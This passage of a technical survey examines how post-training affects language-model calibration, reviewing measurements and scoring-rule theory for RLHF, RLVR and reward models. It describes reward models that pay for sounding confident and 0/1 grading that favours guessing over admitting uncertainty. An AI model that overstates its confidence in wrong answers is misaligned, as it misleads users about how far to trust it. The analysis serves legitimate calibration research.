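| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.521 |

Every model was worst calibrated in its written percentages, where the error was at least three times as large as for the answer letters. Some of that error may come from the format, because a base model has had no training in following instructions, and a model that writes a high number for every option scores very badly when three of the four are wrong. The middle column also measures token probabilities, and calibration there ranges from excellent to poor. Log loss applies to every token, but predicting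 whether a proposed answer is true is different from predicting the answer itself, and a model can be well calibrated on one and not the other.

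## What measurements show about calibration after post-training

Post-training covers the stages after pretraining, such as supervised training on example replies, RLHF and RLVR. The cleanest way to measure its effect on calibration is to test the same model before and after, on the same questions, reading the probability in the same place. Few published measurements do all of this. The best known is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU before and after post-training.

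### The probability of an answer letter

OpenAI read the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the answer letters A, B, C and D. The base model's expected calibration error was 0.007, close to perfect, and it rose to 0.074 after post-training. A change in ability is unlikely to explain the rise, because the base and RLHF models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a separate set of professional and academic exams.

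The ECE of 0.074 is lower than the figures for other models below, but it may not be comparable with them, because OpenAI's plots include all four options of every question, whereas most researchers score only the option the model chose. If a model gives its chosen letter a probability of 1 every time and is right on 85% of questions, its ECE on the chosen letters is 0.15. Over all four options its ECE is 0.075, because each rejected letter has a probability of 0 but is right 5% of the time. GPT-4 got 86.4% of the full MMLU right, which is close to the accuracy in this example, so if OpenAI averaged over all four options, an ECE of 0.074 means severe overconfidence.

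Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had found something similar the year before. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that their RLHF models looked badly calibrated, and that one adjustment, temperature scaling, largely fixed this. A network computes a score for each option and then converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by a number above 1, called the temperature, brings the probabilities closer together. In a choice between two options, the paper's temperature of 2.5 turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%, and leaves 50% unchanged. The model's answers stay the same because the order of the options doesn't change.

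Two later studies tried the same repair on open models. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on MMLU. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on a mixture of MMLU, medical exam questions and school science questions. Both measured confidence as the probability of the chosen answer letter divided by the total probability of the four answer letters.

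| Post-trained model | Study | ECE | ECE with a fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Luo and colleagues | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Luo and colleagues | 0.167 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | Luo and colleagues | 0.238 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.1 Tulu, 8 billion | Xiao and colleagues | 0.195 | 0.113 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | Xiao and colleagues | 0.142 | 0.060 |
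| Olmo 2, 7 billion | Xiao and colleagues | 0.156 | 0.067 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Xiao and colleagues | 0.201 | 0.080 |

A temperature is a very simple re-mapping of a model's outputs. Błasiok and colleagues proved that no such re-mapping can lower a calibrated model's proper loss. For these post-trained models, a fitted temperature lowers the loss substantially. It cut Gemma 3's Brier score from 0.481 to 0.359 without changing any answers. So the models still have most of the information they need for good probabilities, and post-training did much of its damage by pushing those probabilities towards 0 and 1.

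Fitting a temperature improves calibration less completely in the four models that Xiao and colleagues tested, and the improvement doesn't always carry over to other questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in the fitting, the temperature cut Vicuna's ECE from 0.085 to 0.022 but Olmo 2's only from 0.133 to 0.116.

The table can't show how common the problem is, because Xiao and colleagues chose their four models for being notably poorly calibrated. They left out Meta's own release of Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent, which is in tension with their description of the issue as universal. Luo and colleagues did test Meta's instruction-tuned version, and it has the lowest error in the table. The Tulu version starts from the same base model but had different post-training, and its ECE is nearly twice as high. The two studies used different questions, so the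 ratio is only rough, but it suggests that the details of post-training matter a great deal.

Neither table column gives the error before post-training, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured it for two of the models, using answer letters on MMLU. The ECE was 0.066 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.103 for the base version of Gemma 3 27B, compared with 0.108 and 0.238 in the table after post-training. These comparisons require caution because different researchers wrote the prompts, and Kim and Kang found an effect of context. Still, the increase for Gemma is probably too large to come from wording alone.

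### Inside the network

Luo and colleagues also looked at where in the network the change takes place. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the state of any layer into probabilities for the four letters, as if it were the last layer. Luo and colleagues did this for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the probabilities layer by layer.

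When the base and instruction-tuned versions chose the same answer, their probabilities stayed similar through the layers, but the instruction-tuned version ended up more confident. When they chose different answers, their probabilities were almost the same in the early layers and then separated sharply at a middle layer. Temperature scaling suits the first case because only the final confidence is wrong. In the second case, the base model's confidence is in a different answer, so it makes little sense to match it.

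They used this to fit a temperature without using the correct answers. The simplest version adjusts the post-trained model until its confidence matches the base model's, but this barely helped on Llama, reducing ECE from 0.108 to 0.103. Their full method also matches a measure of how steadily the preferred answer builds up across the layers, and gives that measure more weight when the two models diverge sharply. It reduced ECE to 0.029, compared with 0.015 for a temperature fitted with the correct answers. The gain supports the view that the base model provides a usable standard of calibration, though they devised the steadiness measure themselves, and their argument linking it to calibration relies on a bound with an unknown constant.

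### Supervised training and preferences

Post-training has several stages, and comparing the base model with the finished product can't separate their effects. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version trained further on example conversations using log loss, and that version after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

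Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning, as in their other experiments. The base model and the supervised version were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This matches their theory, because the DPO loss, unlike log loss, is not proper. The comparison covers only one lineage of 7-billion-parameter models, but unlike the GPT-4 plots, it isolates the preference stage.

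However, post-trained models aren't always overconfident when confidence is measured by how often they give the same answer across samples. When Nakkiran and colleagues let instruction-tuned models reason before answering, the models were underconfident on grade-school arithmetic and overconfident on harder mathematical problems. As the previous section described, Müller and colleagues found that agreement among samples was well calibrated in such models even after long reasoning. Results based on sampled frequency are therefore more mixed than those based on the probability of an answer letter.

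Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the training stages. They started from LLaMA-7B, Meta's base model from early 2023, and tested calibration on three kinds of single-token prediction: the next token of ordinary text, the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and the answer letter on MMLU. They ran supervised training and RLHF themselves, so they could measure calibration after each pass through the data.

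The loss of calibration came from supervised training. It was largest when training updated all of the model's parameters on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and replies generated by a GPT model. Training on the same amount of data from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote, did less harm, as did using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Calibration generally got worse with each of the three passes through the data, although with LoRA the change was often only about 0.001 per pass. On MMLU, however, calibration improved after one pass through OpenAssistant and after one pass through Alpaca with LoRA, compared with the model before supervised training.

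Zhu and colleagues found that calibration was about the same after RLHF as before it, and that further passes didn't change that. They list this among their main findings as RLHF helping to maintain calibration, but they showed only that RLHF did no noticeable further harm to a model that three passes through Alpaca had already damaged. Their setup may also have made harm less likely. They used LoRA for the RLHF stage, and in their own experiments LoRA had limited the damage from supervised training. GPT-4, rather than people, ranked the replies for the preference data. The result is a counterexample to the claim that RLHF always worsens calibration, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the full-scale RLHF that produced GPT-4.

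The results on supervised training are harder to reconcile, because both studies used log loss for it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration was better after supervised training than after DPO, while Zhu and colleagues found that supervised training was the main source of calibration error. Both results can be right, because a small set of similar replies, seen three times, is a poor substitute for the varied text of pretraining. Zhu and colleagues found that Alpaca's replies clustered together more than the volunteers' did, and they suggest that this lack of variety explains Alpaca's extra harm to calibration. The explanation fits what happened with image classifiers, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test it by varying only the diversity of the data.

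The Vicuna model in the table above is a further reason not to attribute all of the miscalibration to preference training. Xiao and colleagues list it as an RLHF model, but its developers described only supervised training on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. If that was its only post-training, its ECE of 0.142 arose without a preference stage.

### Training on the right answers

Xiao and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows both a strength and a weakness of log loss. They trained their four miscalibrated models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using log loss on the correct letter. This applies a proper score directly to the probability they wanted to calibrate.

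| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu | 0.195 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna | 0.142 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| Olmo 2 | 0.156 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

Calibration also improved on ARC-Challenge, which wasn't in the training data. The four models' calibration errors there fell from between 0.085 and 0.133 to between 0.023 and 0.069. The models also kept what they had learned from preferences, at least by the study's own measure, which is the share of reply pairs in which a model gives the preferred reply the higher probability.

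In a second version, they applied log loss to the text of the questions as well as the answers. Accuracy on the mixed test set rose much further, to between 60% and 85%, but calibration was harder to maintain. Even with an added penalty for miscalibration, ECE was between 0.047 and 0.099. When they removed the penalty, accuracy reached about 90% and calibration was poor. With the penalty alone and no log loss, the model drifted towards random guessing, which gives near-zero ECE and 25% accuracy.

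Xiao and colleagues explain this with a theory of two regimes, in which a model can be perfectly calibrated below some critical accuracy, but calibration and accuracy conflict above it. The critical accuracy is that of the best model with zero calibration error, which nobody can compute for a real network, so the theory is hard to test. High accuracy and calibration also can't conflict in general, since a model that is always right and always certain has no calibration error. A simpler explanation is that five passes over 3,000 questions are enough to overfit when the training signal is strong.

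The first version of the experiment is encouraging for proper scores. Training on a few thousand questions removed most of the miscalibration that post-training had left in the probabilities the model assigns to answer letters. But this was supervised training on known answers, and it corrected probabilities that the model computes rather than ones it writes out.

### What happens during training on checkable answers

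The studies so far compare finished stages of training, but Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, followed one model, Qwen3-8B, through RLVR. They trained it on mathematical problems for about 120 steps, sampling 8 replies to each problem. Its average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

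They call the starting model "Base", but they used Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, in which it answers without a long chain of thought, and Alibaba had apparently already post-trained that model. The curve therefore shows what more reinforcement learning does to a model that was overconfident to begin with. Averages over five sets of competition and other mathematical problems look like this:

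| Where confidence was read | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Positive calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before RLVR | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | After RLVR | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Written confidence | Before RLVR | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Written confidence | After RLVR | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Accuracy differs between the two channels because the model also had to write a confidence in one of them. Positive calibration error is meant to isolate overconfidence, so it adds up the same gaps as ECE but only over the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

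ECE fell in both channels, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that RLVR harms calibration. ECE can fall simply when a model gets more questions right. For example, a hypothetical model that answers every mathematics question with 95% confidence and is right half the time has an ECE of 0.45. If training raises its confidence to 98% and its accuracy to 70%, its ECE falls to 0.28. Yet the model is now more confident in its wrong answers, and its confidence still doesn't distinguish them from its right ones.

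A model that answers a share $a$ of questions correctly can overstate its confidence by at most $1-a$ on average, so the largest possible overconfidence shrinks as accuracy grows. Nakkiran and colleagues plotted this limit. Among their overconfident models, they found little relation between accuracy and calibration error apart from the one this limit imposes.

Ma and colleagues added positive calibration error to their results because of this problem, but the measure doesn't solve it. In the invented example, confidence exceeds accuracy everywhere, so positive calibration error equals ECE and falls just as much. By definition, positive calibration error can never exceed ECE, because it counts only some of the same gaps. Yet for the token probabilities after RLVR, they report a positive calibration error of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248, so they must have computed at least one of the two differently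 from how they define it.

The confidence curve doesn't match the table either. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so a confidence of 0.98 with an accuracy of 60.4% would require an ECE of at least 0.376. The curve may come from different questions, perhaps the training problems. The text also attributes the rise in positive calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362 to AIME24, a competition with only 30 problems. In the table, those figures are averages over all five sets, and the AIME24 figures are 0.431 and 0.505.

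It is also unclear what "confidence" means here. The formula multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, so for a 500-token solution to have a confidence of 0.88, the typical token would need a probability of about 0.9997. That is implausible for ordinary mathematical prose. Perhaps the score covers only the final answer, or averages over the tokens.

These problems make the 0.312 and 0.362 figures weak evidence. The rise in confidence is easier to believe because measuring it requires neither accuracy nor binning, and it agrees with the finding of Damani and colleagues that ordinary reinforcement learning harmed calibration. The AUROC figures are also informative, because a general rise in accuracy or confidence doesn't automatically change them. On mathematics they fell in both channels, and after training, written confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely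 better than chance.

The pattern was different on programming problems. Ma and colleagues trained another copy of the model on them and tested it on three sets. AUROC rose on all three, from 0.634 to 0.693, from 0.659 to 0.788, and from 0.802 to 0.821. ECE fell on the two hard sets but rose slightly, from 0.077 to 0.083, on the easiest set, where the model was already right 90% of the time. RLVR improved the model's programming and, on this evidence, also slightly improved how well its confidence separated correct programs from incorrect ones.

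*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao et al., 2025) compared reasoning models that developers had trained in different ways. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning improved calibration, while either one alone harmed it. The models came from different developers, so other differences between them may have contributed. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each stage adds a fixed amount of overconfidence.

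### What models write about their own confidence

Written confidence is often poorly calibrated before post-training, which leaves little calibration to damage. The base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested had ECEs of 0.17 to 0.52 when they wrote a percentage. Training a model to follow instructions could plausibly improve on that.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) compared the confidence that post-trained models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, wrote out with the probability of their answers. On three question sets covering trivia, science and common misconceptions, the written confidence was usually better calibrated, often with about half the ECE. Companies didn't offer token probabilities for many of these models, so the study estimated the probability of an answer by sampling ten replies and counting how often it appeared.

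The finding compares written confidence with answer probabilities after RLHF. It is often quoted as good news about RLHF, but it doesn't show whether written confidence got better or worse. If RLHF pushes answer probabilities towards certainty, written confidence can be the better calibrated of the two without having improved. Zhu and colleagues point out that studies of closed models can't show how training affects calibration, because outsiders have no access to the earlier stages.

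*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compares open models after supervised training with versions of the same models trained further with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm most common in RLHF. It reports that RLHF tends to make models overstate their confidence in words. This is compatible with the earlier result, because RLHF can make written confidence less well calibrated and still leave it better calibrated than the sampled frequencies.

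Reasoning models seem to be better calibrated. Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six of them with similar models that don't reason at length. On six sets of questions, the reasoning models' written confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to what the models do in their chains of thought, such as trying another approach or going back on an earlier step. The stated confidence became more accurate as the reasoning continued. The other models also improved when examples in the prompt led them to reason in the same way.

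That last result suggests that the benefit comes largely from reasoning before stating a number, and less from the reward that produced this behavior. This would also explain why Ma and colleagues saw no such benefit on mathematics. They trained and tested Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, so it had less chance to detect a mistake before writing a percentage. No one has yet tested the two explanations against each other by applying the same RLVR to one model with long reasoning and one without.

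### Commercial models

For commercial models, outsiders can usually measure only the finished model. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports how often two OpenAI models from 2024 gave their MMLU answers a token probability of exactly 1.0. GPT-4o did so on 22.7% of the questions, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did so on 45.7%. The frequency varied strongly between model families, and such probabilities were especially common in OpenAI's models.

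A recorded probability of exactly 1 is hard to correct because temperature scaling leaves it at 1, and users cannot rank the questions that share it. Even so, the study's recalibration method kept GPT-4o's ECE at or below 0.048 on every test. This suggests that GPT-4o was usually right when it assigned a probability of 1, and that its other probabilities still carried information, as they did in the open models. We cannot tell how much of the certainty came from post-training, because OpenAI has not published the matching figures for the base model. Some of it would be appropriate in any model that can easily answer many of the questions.

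The most commonly seen calibration figure for newer models comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by academic experts. Models give each answer with a written confidence between 0% and 100%, and the paper reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which weights large gaps between confidence and accuracy more heavily than ECE does. In the first results, from early 2025, every model had an error above 70% and answered fewer than 15% of the questions correctly.

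Those errors are very large, but they depend heavily on the choice of questions. The organizers kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed, so a model that was perfectly calibrated on ordinary questions would look overconfident on this set. The error also falls as accuracy rises, even if the model reports confidence in the same way. A model that always writes 90% has an error of 85 points if it is right 5% of the time, and of 40 points if it is right half the time. Comparing successive models by this number therefore mixes up calibration with knowledge. A more useful report would add the average confidence in wrong answers and the AUROC.

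The test has no base-model results either, and they would be hard to add because a base model has not learned to follow an instruction to state its confidence. Developers could publish a comparison like OpenAI's for GPT-4 in 2023, with token probabilities on the same questions before and after each stage of post-training. For models with a long chain of thought, they would also need sampled answers, because token probability is a poor guide there. Without these figures, claims about how post-training affects the strongest models rest on extrapolation from open models, most of which have 7 to 30 billion parameters.

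Within those limits, the evidence for overconfidence after post-training is strongest for the probabilities models assign to answer letters. Several groups have found it there, and rescaling with a single temperature often removes most of it. The evidence is weaker for sampled answers and weakest for written confidence, which is poorly calibrated at first and can improve. Post-training often worsens calibration, but the effect depends on the training recipe as well as on how confidence is measured. Results differ between the two versions of Llama 3.1, and between one pass through a varied data set and three passes through a uniform one.

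## Why the usual reinforcement rewards are not proper payments

During post-training, the probabilities that models assign to answer letters tend to move towards 0 and 1. Scoring-rule theory predicts this movement from the form of the reward. RLVR is the simplest case, since the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is right with probability 0.7. If the model answers A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

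$$
0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q .
$$

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A has a 70% chance of being right, and the model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward rises in a straight line with how often the model answers A, so it is highest when the model always answers A. A model that answers A in 70% of its runs earns 0.58 on average, and one that always answers A earns 0.70. With more than two answers, the expected reward is the average of the answers' chances of being right, weighted by how often the model gives each one. That average can't exceed the highest chance, so a model earns the most by always giving the most likely answer.

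The 0/1 reward is equivalent to the absolute-error rule. The expected rewards of 0.58 and 0.70 are 1 minus the expected errors of 0.42 and 0.30 under that rule. The reward is sensible for training a model to pick the best answer. It is improper only as a scoring rule for the probabilities with which the model picks each answer, but researchers are measuring those probabilities when they look at token probability or sampled frequency.

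### Where the 0.7 comes from

Every RLVR training question has a known answer, so for each one the chance that A is right is either 0 or 1. A proper loss is then lowest when the model is certain of the right answer, which is also when the 0/1 reward is highest. The two favor different probabilities when the model can't distinguish questions that have different answers. Suppose 100 questions look alike to the model, and the answer is A for 70 of them and B for 30. The model has to give A nearly the same probability on all of them. Log loss and the Brier score are lowest when that probability is 70%, while the 0/1 reward is highest when it is 100%. The 70% is therefore a frequency in a group of similar cases, as it was in the argument about log loss.

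Ma and colleagues describe the same problem as a linear programme. The expected reward is a linear function of the probabilities of all possible replies, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where one reply has all the probability. Every correct reply earns 1, so any mixture of correct replies is also optimal, and Ma and colleagues go too far in concluding that any optimal model gives the same reply every time. A model can vary its wording and reasoning without losing reward, but it loses reward whenever it gives a less likely answer, which is enough to make it overconfident.

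They add that a network's outputs change smoothly with its input, so a network that is certain on its training questions will also be certain on similar new ones, including some that it gets wrong. This is plausible, but it applies just as well to a network that became certain by minimizing log loss on too few examples, so it doesn't explain why RLVR in particular should cause overconfidence.

### The direction of each update

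Training approaches the optimum in small steps, so the effect of each step matters. Networks usually represent a probability through its log-odds, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. In the example, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of A is $0.4\,q(1-q)$, which is positive for every $q$ between 0 and 1. Updates become smaller as the model approaches certainty, but on average they keep raising $q$. Stopping early therefore leaves the model only somewhat overconfident, and further training makes the overconfidence worse.

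GRPO, the algorithm that Ma and colleagues used as their baseline, samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This doesn't change the direction of the average update. With two answers and large groups, the slope becomes $0.4\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so it shrinks more slowly near certainty. At $q=0.99$ it is ten times as large as without the division. In a group of 8, though, all the replies will usually agree at $q=0.99$, and GRPO then makes no update.

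Once the model has written its reasoning and answer, its reward is the same whether it then writes a confidence of 60% or 99%. A single update makes the number that followed a correct answer more likely, but these changes cancel out across many samples because any other number would have received the same reward. The stated confidence is then changed only by random noise and by the side effects of updating parameters that the model also uses to write numbers. Damani and colleagues similarly attribute the loss of calibration to rewards that do not penalize guessing.

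The reward in RLVR does nothing to keep a model's written confidence tied to whether its answer is correct, so the theory does not predict whether that confidence will be too high or too low. This fits the mixed measurements of written confidence better than a prediction of consistent overconfidence would.

### One term makes the update proper

Subtracting the model's probability for its answer from the reward removes the problem for sampled answers. The model samples an answer $a$ from its own probabilities $q$ and receives $c_a-q_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A correct answer earns 0.9 if the model gave it a probability of 10%, but 0.05 if the model gave it 95%. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) give the derivation in *Narrow Decision Models* and credit the observation to Anthony Maio, who used this reward in a small open model that chooses among listed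 options.

REINFORCE, the basic algorithm for this kind of training, multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled answer. It treats the reward as a constant, even though the reward here depends on $q_a$. The average update is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_a q_a\,(c_a-q_a)\,\nabla\ln q_a
&=\sum_a (c_a-q_a)\,\nabla q_a\\
&=-\tfrac12\,\nabla\sum_a (q_a-c_a)^2 .
\end{aligned}
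$$

The first step uses $q_a\nabla\ln q_a=\nabla q_a$. The last line is minus half the gradient of Brier's original score, which sums the squared errors over all outcomes. So, on average, sampling an answer and rewarding it in this way trains the model exactly as the Brier score would.

In the example where A is right 70% of the time, the average slopes with respect to the log-odds of A are as follows.

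| Probability of A | Reward 1 or 0 | Reward minus $q_a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.70 | 0.084 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.036 | −0.036 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | −0.006 |

Both rewards move an undecided model towards A at the same rate. The corrected update stops when the model's probability of answering A reaches 0.70, because each answer is then right exactly as often as the model gives it. Above 0.70, the update moves the model away from A.

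Training must treat the reward as a constant. An agent that understood the payment and maximized it would report 0.6 instead of 0.7, because its expected payment, $0.7q+0.3(1-q)-q^2-(1-q)^2$, is highest at $q=0.6$. Deducting $q_a/2$ instead of $q_a$ would make 0.7 the best report for such an agent. The payment $c_a-q_a$ is therefore not a proper scoring rule in the sense of the theorem, but REINFORCE turns it into training by a proper score. A payment can be right for a rational agent but wrong for a training algorithm, or the reverse, so a developer has to check both the reward formula and the update.

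The correction does not have to reduce accuracy. In the example, a calibrated model that samples its answers is right 58% of the time, but a user who takes the model's most probable answer is still right 70% of the time.

Sampling is useful when the developer can observe the outcome of only the chosen action. If an office sends a document to the wrong department, for example, it learns that the choice was wrong but not which department was right. Antunes and colleagues work at Softplan, a company whose models sort legal documents, and they train on synthetic documents with known labels. They minimize proper scores directly, because sampling would reach the same optimum with more noise.

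The method also needs $q_a$, the total probability of the answer. For a choice among listed options, the network computes this number directly. But a reasoning model can reach the same answer through many chains of thought, and $q_a$ is the sum of their probabilities. The developer could estimate it from the share of sampled replies that give that answer, but not from the token probability at the end of one chain.

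### The optimum under RLHF

RLHF replaces the 0/1 reward with a reward model's score, and developers usually add a penalty for departing from the model they started with. Write $q^0_a$ for the starting model's probability of reply $a$, $r_a$ for its reward, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The quantity to maximize is

$$
\sum_a q_a r_a-\beta\sum_a q_a\ln\frac{q_a}{q^0_a}.
$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only when they are equal. If $\beta=0$, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the objective doesn't refer to the starting model at all, and the trained model may forget what it knew. For positive $\beta$ the best distribution is

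$$
q^*_a=\frac{q^0_a\,e^{r_a/\beta}}{Z},
$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) rewrites the whole objective as $\beta\ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $q$ from $q^*$. Only the divergence depends on $q$, so the objective is highest when $q=q^*$. The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and notes that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

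Suppose a calibrated base model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, and the average reward for each answer equals its chance of being right. The base odds of A are 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. With $\beta=0.2$, the reward multiplies them by $e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.2}=e^2$, or 7.39. The new odds are 17.2, which gives A a probability of 0.945.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Probability of A at the optimum |
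|---|---|
| No reward, base model only | 0.700 |
| 1.0 | 0.777 |
| 0.5 | 0.839 |
| 0.2 | 0.945 |
| 0.1 | 0.992 |

A stronger penalty reduces the distortion, but no finite penalty prevents it unless the two answers earn the same reward. Pretraining draws the model towards the frequencies in its data, whereas this objective draws it towards those frequencies multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Repeating the process makes the distortion worse. If a developer takes the model at 0.945 as the new starting point and trains it again with the same $\beta$, the odds grow by another factor of 7.39 and the probability reaches 0.992. Two rounds at $\beta = 0.2$ have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 0.1$.

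The formula also covers RLVR with a penalty. If the network can recognize a question and distinguish correct replies from incorrect ones, every correct reply gets the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. The correct replies then keep their relative probabilities from the base model, so even a small penalty removes any incentive to converge on a single wording.

### When the distortion is a change of temperature

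The formula suggests why a single fitted temperature often repairs much of the overconfidence in answer letters. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows that adding the starting model's log-probability to the reward is equivalent to changing that model's temperature. If the entire reward is $k\ln q^0_a$ plus a constant, the optimum is $(q^0_a)^{1+k/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to 1, which is the starting model at a temperature of $\beta/(\beta+k)$. This temperature is the same for every question, so dividing all the log-probabilities by $1+k/\beta$ recovers the starting model exactly.

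*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) examines an extreme case in which the reward is the base model's log-probability, with no penalty. This reward contains no information about whether replies are correct, yet a model that maximizes it puts all its probability on the base model's most likely reply. Reinforcement learning on this reward was highly unstable in practice.

If the base model is calibrated, rewards for correct answers can have a similar effect to rewards based on the logarithms of its probabilities. When a question has two possible answers, any distortion that doesn't reverse their order is equivalent to a change of temperature, so we need to check whether the same temperature works for different questions. In the next table, $\beta$ is still 0.2 and the average reward for each answer again equals its chance of being right.

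| Base probability | After training | Temperature that undoes the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.803 | 3.47 |
| 0.70 | 0.945 | 3.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.998 | 2.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 2.07 |

A temperature of 3.36 restores the second row exactly and the first almost exactly, but it turns the 0.998 in the third row into 0.863 instead of 0.90. A single temperature removes most of the error, much as it did for the post-trained models in the previous section. The agreement is only suggestive, because a reward model's score is not a probability of being right and real training stops before reaching the optimum.

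Temperature scaling can't repair every case. Suppose the reward model scores B higher than A, with 0.6 against 0.4, perhaps because B is more pleasing. With $\beta=0.2$, the probability of A falls from 0.70 to 0.46. Temperature scaling keeps the answers in the same order of probability, so it can't make A the more probable answer again.

### Reward models that favour confidence

In RLHF a written confidence is part of the reply, so the reward model's score can depend on it. Leng and colleagues tested how in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better reply ("chosen") and a worse one ("rejected"). They told the reward model that replies should end with a confidence from 0 to 10, and added either a high confidence (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to each reply. They tried this on ArmoRM, a reward model for reinforcement learning,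 and on Tulu 2 DPO, a language model that can act as a reward model because of its preference training. The percentages here are calculated from their counts, which cover roughly 3,000 comparisons in each case.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected reply scores above chosen reply, no confidence shown | 8% | 25% |
| Rejected reply with high confidence scores above chosen reply with low confidence | 59% | 36% |
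| High confidence scores above low, same chosen reply | 97% | 60% |
| High confidence scores above low, same rejected reply | 87% | 59% |

A reward that encouraged honest confidence would favour high stated confidence on good replies and low stated confidence on bad ones. ArmoRM favoured high confidence on both, strongly enough to reverse its ranking of the replies themselves in most pairs. By the formula for the optimum, a fixed bonus for sounding sure multiplies the odds of sounding sure by the same factor whether the answer is right or wrong. With a bonus of 0.3 and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 20, which raises a model's probability of stating high confidence from 50% to 95%.

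The test is somewhat artificial because preference data rarely contains numerical confidences, so the reward models were trained on few of them. Counts of comparisons also don't show how large the bonus is. A rejected reply may be correct but badly written, so high confidence in it isn't always a mistake. The second model's bias was far weaker than the first's, so the size of the effect probably varies a lot between reward models.

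Leng and colleagues also changed the reward, which is better evidence that it matters. In one method, they trained the reward model further to prefer high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones. Compared with ordinary PPO, the resulting version of Llama 3 8B had an ECE 6.44 points lower on grade-school arithmetic, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. In the other method, they left the reward model alone, removed the confidence before scoring the reply, and then added

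$$
2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)
$$

to the reward, where $\hat r$ is the reply's score, $\bar r$ is a running average of scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This also reduced calibration error across their tests.

Neither adding a confidence term to the reward nor retraining the reward model makes the reward a proper scoring rule. The added term is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so a model maximizes it by reporting 10 out of 10 for any reply that scores above average and 0 for any that scores below. The retrained reward model isn't trained to score a confidence of 7 above a confidence of 10 on a reply that is probably good. Both methods reward a model for stating higher confidence in good replies than in bad ones, which can lower expected calibration error (ECE) considerably if the model was highly confident in everything to begin with.

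### Why guessing is better than saying "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the choice between answering and abstaining. On a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" always earns 0, so any answer with some chance of being right earns more on average. A random guess at a birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. They prove that answering is the better choice whatever the test-taker believes, however vaguely, as long as the test-taker knows how the test is graded.

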